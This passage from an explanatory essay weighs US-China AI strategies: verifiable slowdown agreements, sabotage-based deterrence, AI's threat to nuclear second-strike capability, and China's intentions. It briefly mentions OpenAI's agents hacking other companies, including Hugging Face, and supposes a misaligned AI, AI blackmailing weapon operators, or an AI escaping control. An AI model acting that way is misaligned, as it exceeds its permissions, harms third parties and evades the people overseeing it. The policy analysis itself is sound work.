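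| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Develops AI as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while staying ahead of China |
| B | Slows down a little more and also tries to slow China, by export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut down development |

Plan A assumes that neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to see whether the other is cheating. The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would send all new chips to registered data centres of two kinds. One kind would run finished models for customers. Its activity would stay as private as it is today, and the connections between its chips would be too slow for efficient training.

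The other kind would handle research and training. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would work there, and the centres would publish everything they did. Outside scientists could then study how each model was trained and judge whether it was safe. Companies that were behind could also use the published methods to catch up. Kokotajlo wants this because he sees several companies in one country as "a monopoly waiting to happen", which their government could create by nationalising them all.

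Thomas Larsen, who led the work on the scenario, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even at that pace, AI in the scenario matches top human professionals in almost every field by 2035, and countries agree to limits such as letting their economies double at most once a year.

The main danger is that the agreement might collapse after years of chip production. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much about ten times as fast. At the tenfold speed, a takeoff that would have lasted a year might take five or six weeks.

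This is why the plan includes mutually assured compute destruction. Both governments would have switches that could destroy the new data centres. If they didn't trust the switches, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then easily seize the other's centres in a crisis, and the owners would probably destroy their chips before that happened. Kokotajlo hopes this would give a frightened government an alternative to firing missiles. But by then both economies would depend heavily on these centres, so using the switches would do enormous damage.

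Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate for Plan A or Plan S. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would fall back on Plan B, developing AI as slowly as possible without losing to China. Kokotajlo regrets that in *AI 2040* nothing important happens before the agreement. He now thinks strong American rules should come first, because China would be more likely to join a system that already worked.

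Even Plan A's supporters think it is unlikely. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of Plan A's chances from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would be most likely to reject the terms of the bargain that give China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the front. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as a way to hold China back. Inspectors can check whether each country is keeping its promises, but that wouldn't resolve the disagreement over who should be ahead.

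Anthropic thinks the United States would have the best chance of productive talks if it had a large lead. A large lead would strengthen the country's bargaining position, but it might also reduce its interest in a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model of technology-sharing agreements, the leader refuses to share once it no longer fears losing. A lead of several months, with both sides unsure how the race would end, may make an agreement more likely than the two-year lead Anthropic hopes for.

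### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A country that is far behind may decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this danger as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any project that was about to give a rival overwhelming superiority. A state that expected its project to be sabotaged would have less reason to start it.

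Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states could carry out the threat. The largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily. Most developers have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a project in which large numbers of AI systems designed their successors without human involvement. States would start with milder interference to warn the rival, and become more aggressive if the rival continued.

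Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Here the threat is to stop the project before it succeeds, which can work even if nobody can prove who sabotaged it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives several precedents, including Allied sabotage of Germany's atomic bomb programme and American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage may only delay a rival's project.

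The proposal depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. David Abecassis, one of its critics, thinks AI might go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give months to years. But even months may not be enough. Suppose a spy agency needs three months to be confident that a rival has automated its research, and its government needs two more to prepare an attack. The government could attack after five months, which is soon enough to stop a 12-month takeoff but too late to stop a four-month one.

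A state could well be slow to detect a rival's progress toward superintelligence. OpenAI's agents were hacking other companies in July 2026, but detailed reports on the incident did not appear until late August, even though OpenAI was not running a secret military project. A state could act on earlier signs, such as unusual chip purchases, but it would then be more likely to attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

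Iskander Rehman and colleagues, also critics of the proposal, warn about such premature attacks. They add that a state might not be deterred, since giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that premature attacks are a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that agreed inspections and clear warnings would make them less likely. They also think that a state determined to continue would have to spend so much protecting its project that it would progress more slowly. These replies are strongest where they rely on inspections, which would be useful with or without a threat of sabotage.

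Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry more about escalation. A state that couldn't sabotage its rival by hacking might see few alternatives to force. Orders could also fail to reach someone in the chain of command. And as chips and algorithms improved, states would need less hardware to build dangerous AI, so deterrence might work only for a few years. But they accept that an uncontrolled race would also make nuclear war more likely, and they cannot determine which is worse.

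Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, could be drawn into such a conflict.

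Plan B uses sabotage for a different purpose than the deterrence proposal, which targets whichever country comes closest to superintelligence. Under Plan B, the United States would sabotage China to stay ahead while slowing its own AI development. China could easily mistake this for an attempt to gain permanent superiority, and might sabotage the United States in return.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

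A large lead in AI would be much less decisive against a country that could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons, an ability known as second-strike capability. An attacker could try to remove this ability by destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed these possibilities in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They think AI would help most with finding missile launchers that move by road, because it can search huge numbers of satellite images. The defender could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

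Submarines are much harder to find. Radar hardly works under water, the ocean is vast and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided without first detecting each other. AI might pick out faint signals by combining data from thousands of sensors, but the defender could confuse it by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

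Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even a 95% effective first strike would not give a country dominance. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only 60%. To be 99% sure of sinking them all, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each.

An attacker could test its missiles and sensors separately, but it also couldn't rehearse a simultaneous attack on the rival's real weapons or the computer networks that control them. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons relying on an AI's calculation that nothing would go wrong. If the AI might be misaligned, the president would have to trust its motives as well as its calculations.

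The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state could protect its command networks by disconnecting them from all others. If a rival built a perfect missile defence, the state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the rival's territory instead. Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who operate the weapons. He thinks AI is more likely to help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction than to let one great power conquer another.

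A fast takeoff makes deterrence less secure, because defenders need time to adapt. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI improves a country's military with how fast its rivals respond. If the improvements come faster than the responses, there may be periods when a first strike looks possible. Better software for analysing existing satellite images would be especially dangerous, since a rival might not know about it. A rival would notice new sensors being placed across an ocean or a vast missile defence system being built, and would have years to respond before either was finished.

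Militaries would also be slow to use what AI made possible. They would have to test new systems and change their plans and organisation, and mistakes could start a nuclear war. So a six-month lead might create an enormous capability gap without producing a usable first strike.

If nuclear deterrence holds, the United States has less to lose by coming second to China. It might suffer economically and face more cyberattacks and political pressure, but China could not safely invade it. However, nuclear weapons would not protect people inside China from automated repression, or anyone from an AI that had escaped control.

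Even a mistaken belief that AI could defeat deterrence might start a war. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter that leaders act on what they think a rival can do, so fear of a first strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before very advanced AI, so she suggests a faster but more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

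Kreps's argument depends on openness, because a fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but also leave each side less time to find out what the other was doing. Inspections during a slower takeoff would reduce the uncertainty without creating the problem Brundage worries about.

### Is China racing?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That is a broader goal than building superintelligence first. The article reports evidence that the American story of a race misrepresents China's priorities, has damaged cooperation, and has distorted debates about regulation in both countries.

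Anthropic's own description of Chinese policy partly supports these critics. The company says Beijing's "AI+" initiative gives high priority to spreading AI through the economy and the state, and to AI that controls robots. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so.

American officials have often been more explicit about racing. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

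China's government has also acknowledged the dangers of AI. In November 2023, it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A year later, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move.

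None of these statements limits how powerful an AI China may build. A country that is behind also has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. China's restraint so far may reflect its shortage of chips more than its intentions, since executives at its leading AI companies say a lack of computing power is what holds them back. But American officials can't treat that shortage as proof that China would race if it could.

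Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects to the comparison with a race because a country that builds a superintelligence first and then loses control of it has not won anything. He told the AI Futures Project that it was reinforcing a harmful idea by writing so much about racing China. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right. He wrote in terms of a race because policymakers in Washington already did, and he wanted to show them a way out of it.

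The United States could learn more about China's intentions by offering mutual inspections than by studying its speeches. If China planned to race in secret, it would have to refuse the inspectors or hide computing centres from them, and hiding the centres would be hard to keep up for long. Refusal would not prove that China was racing, since it might want to protect military secrets.
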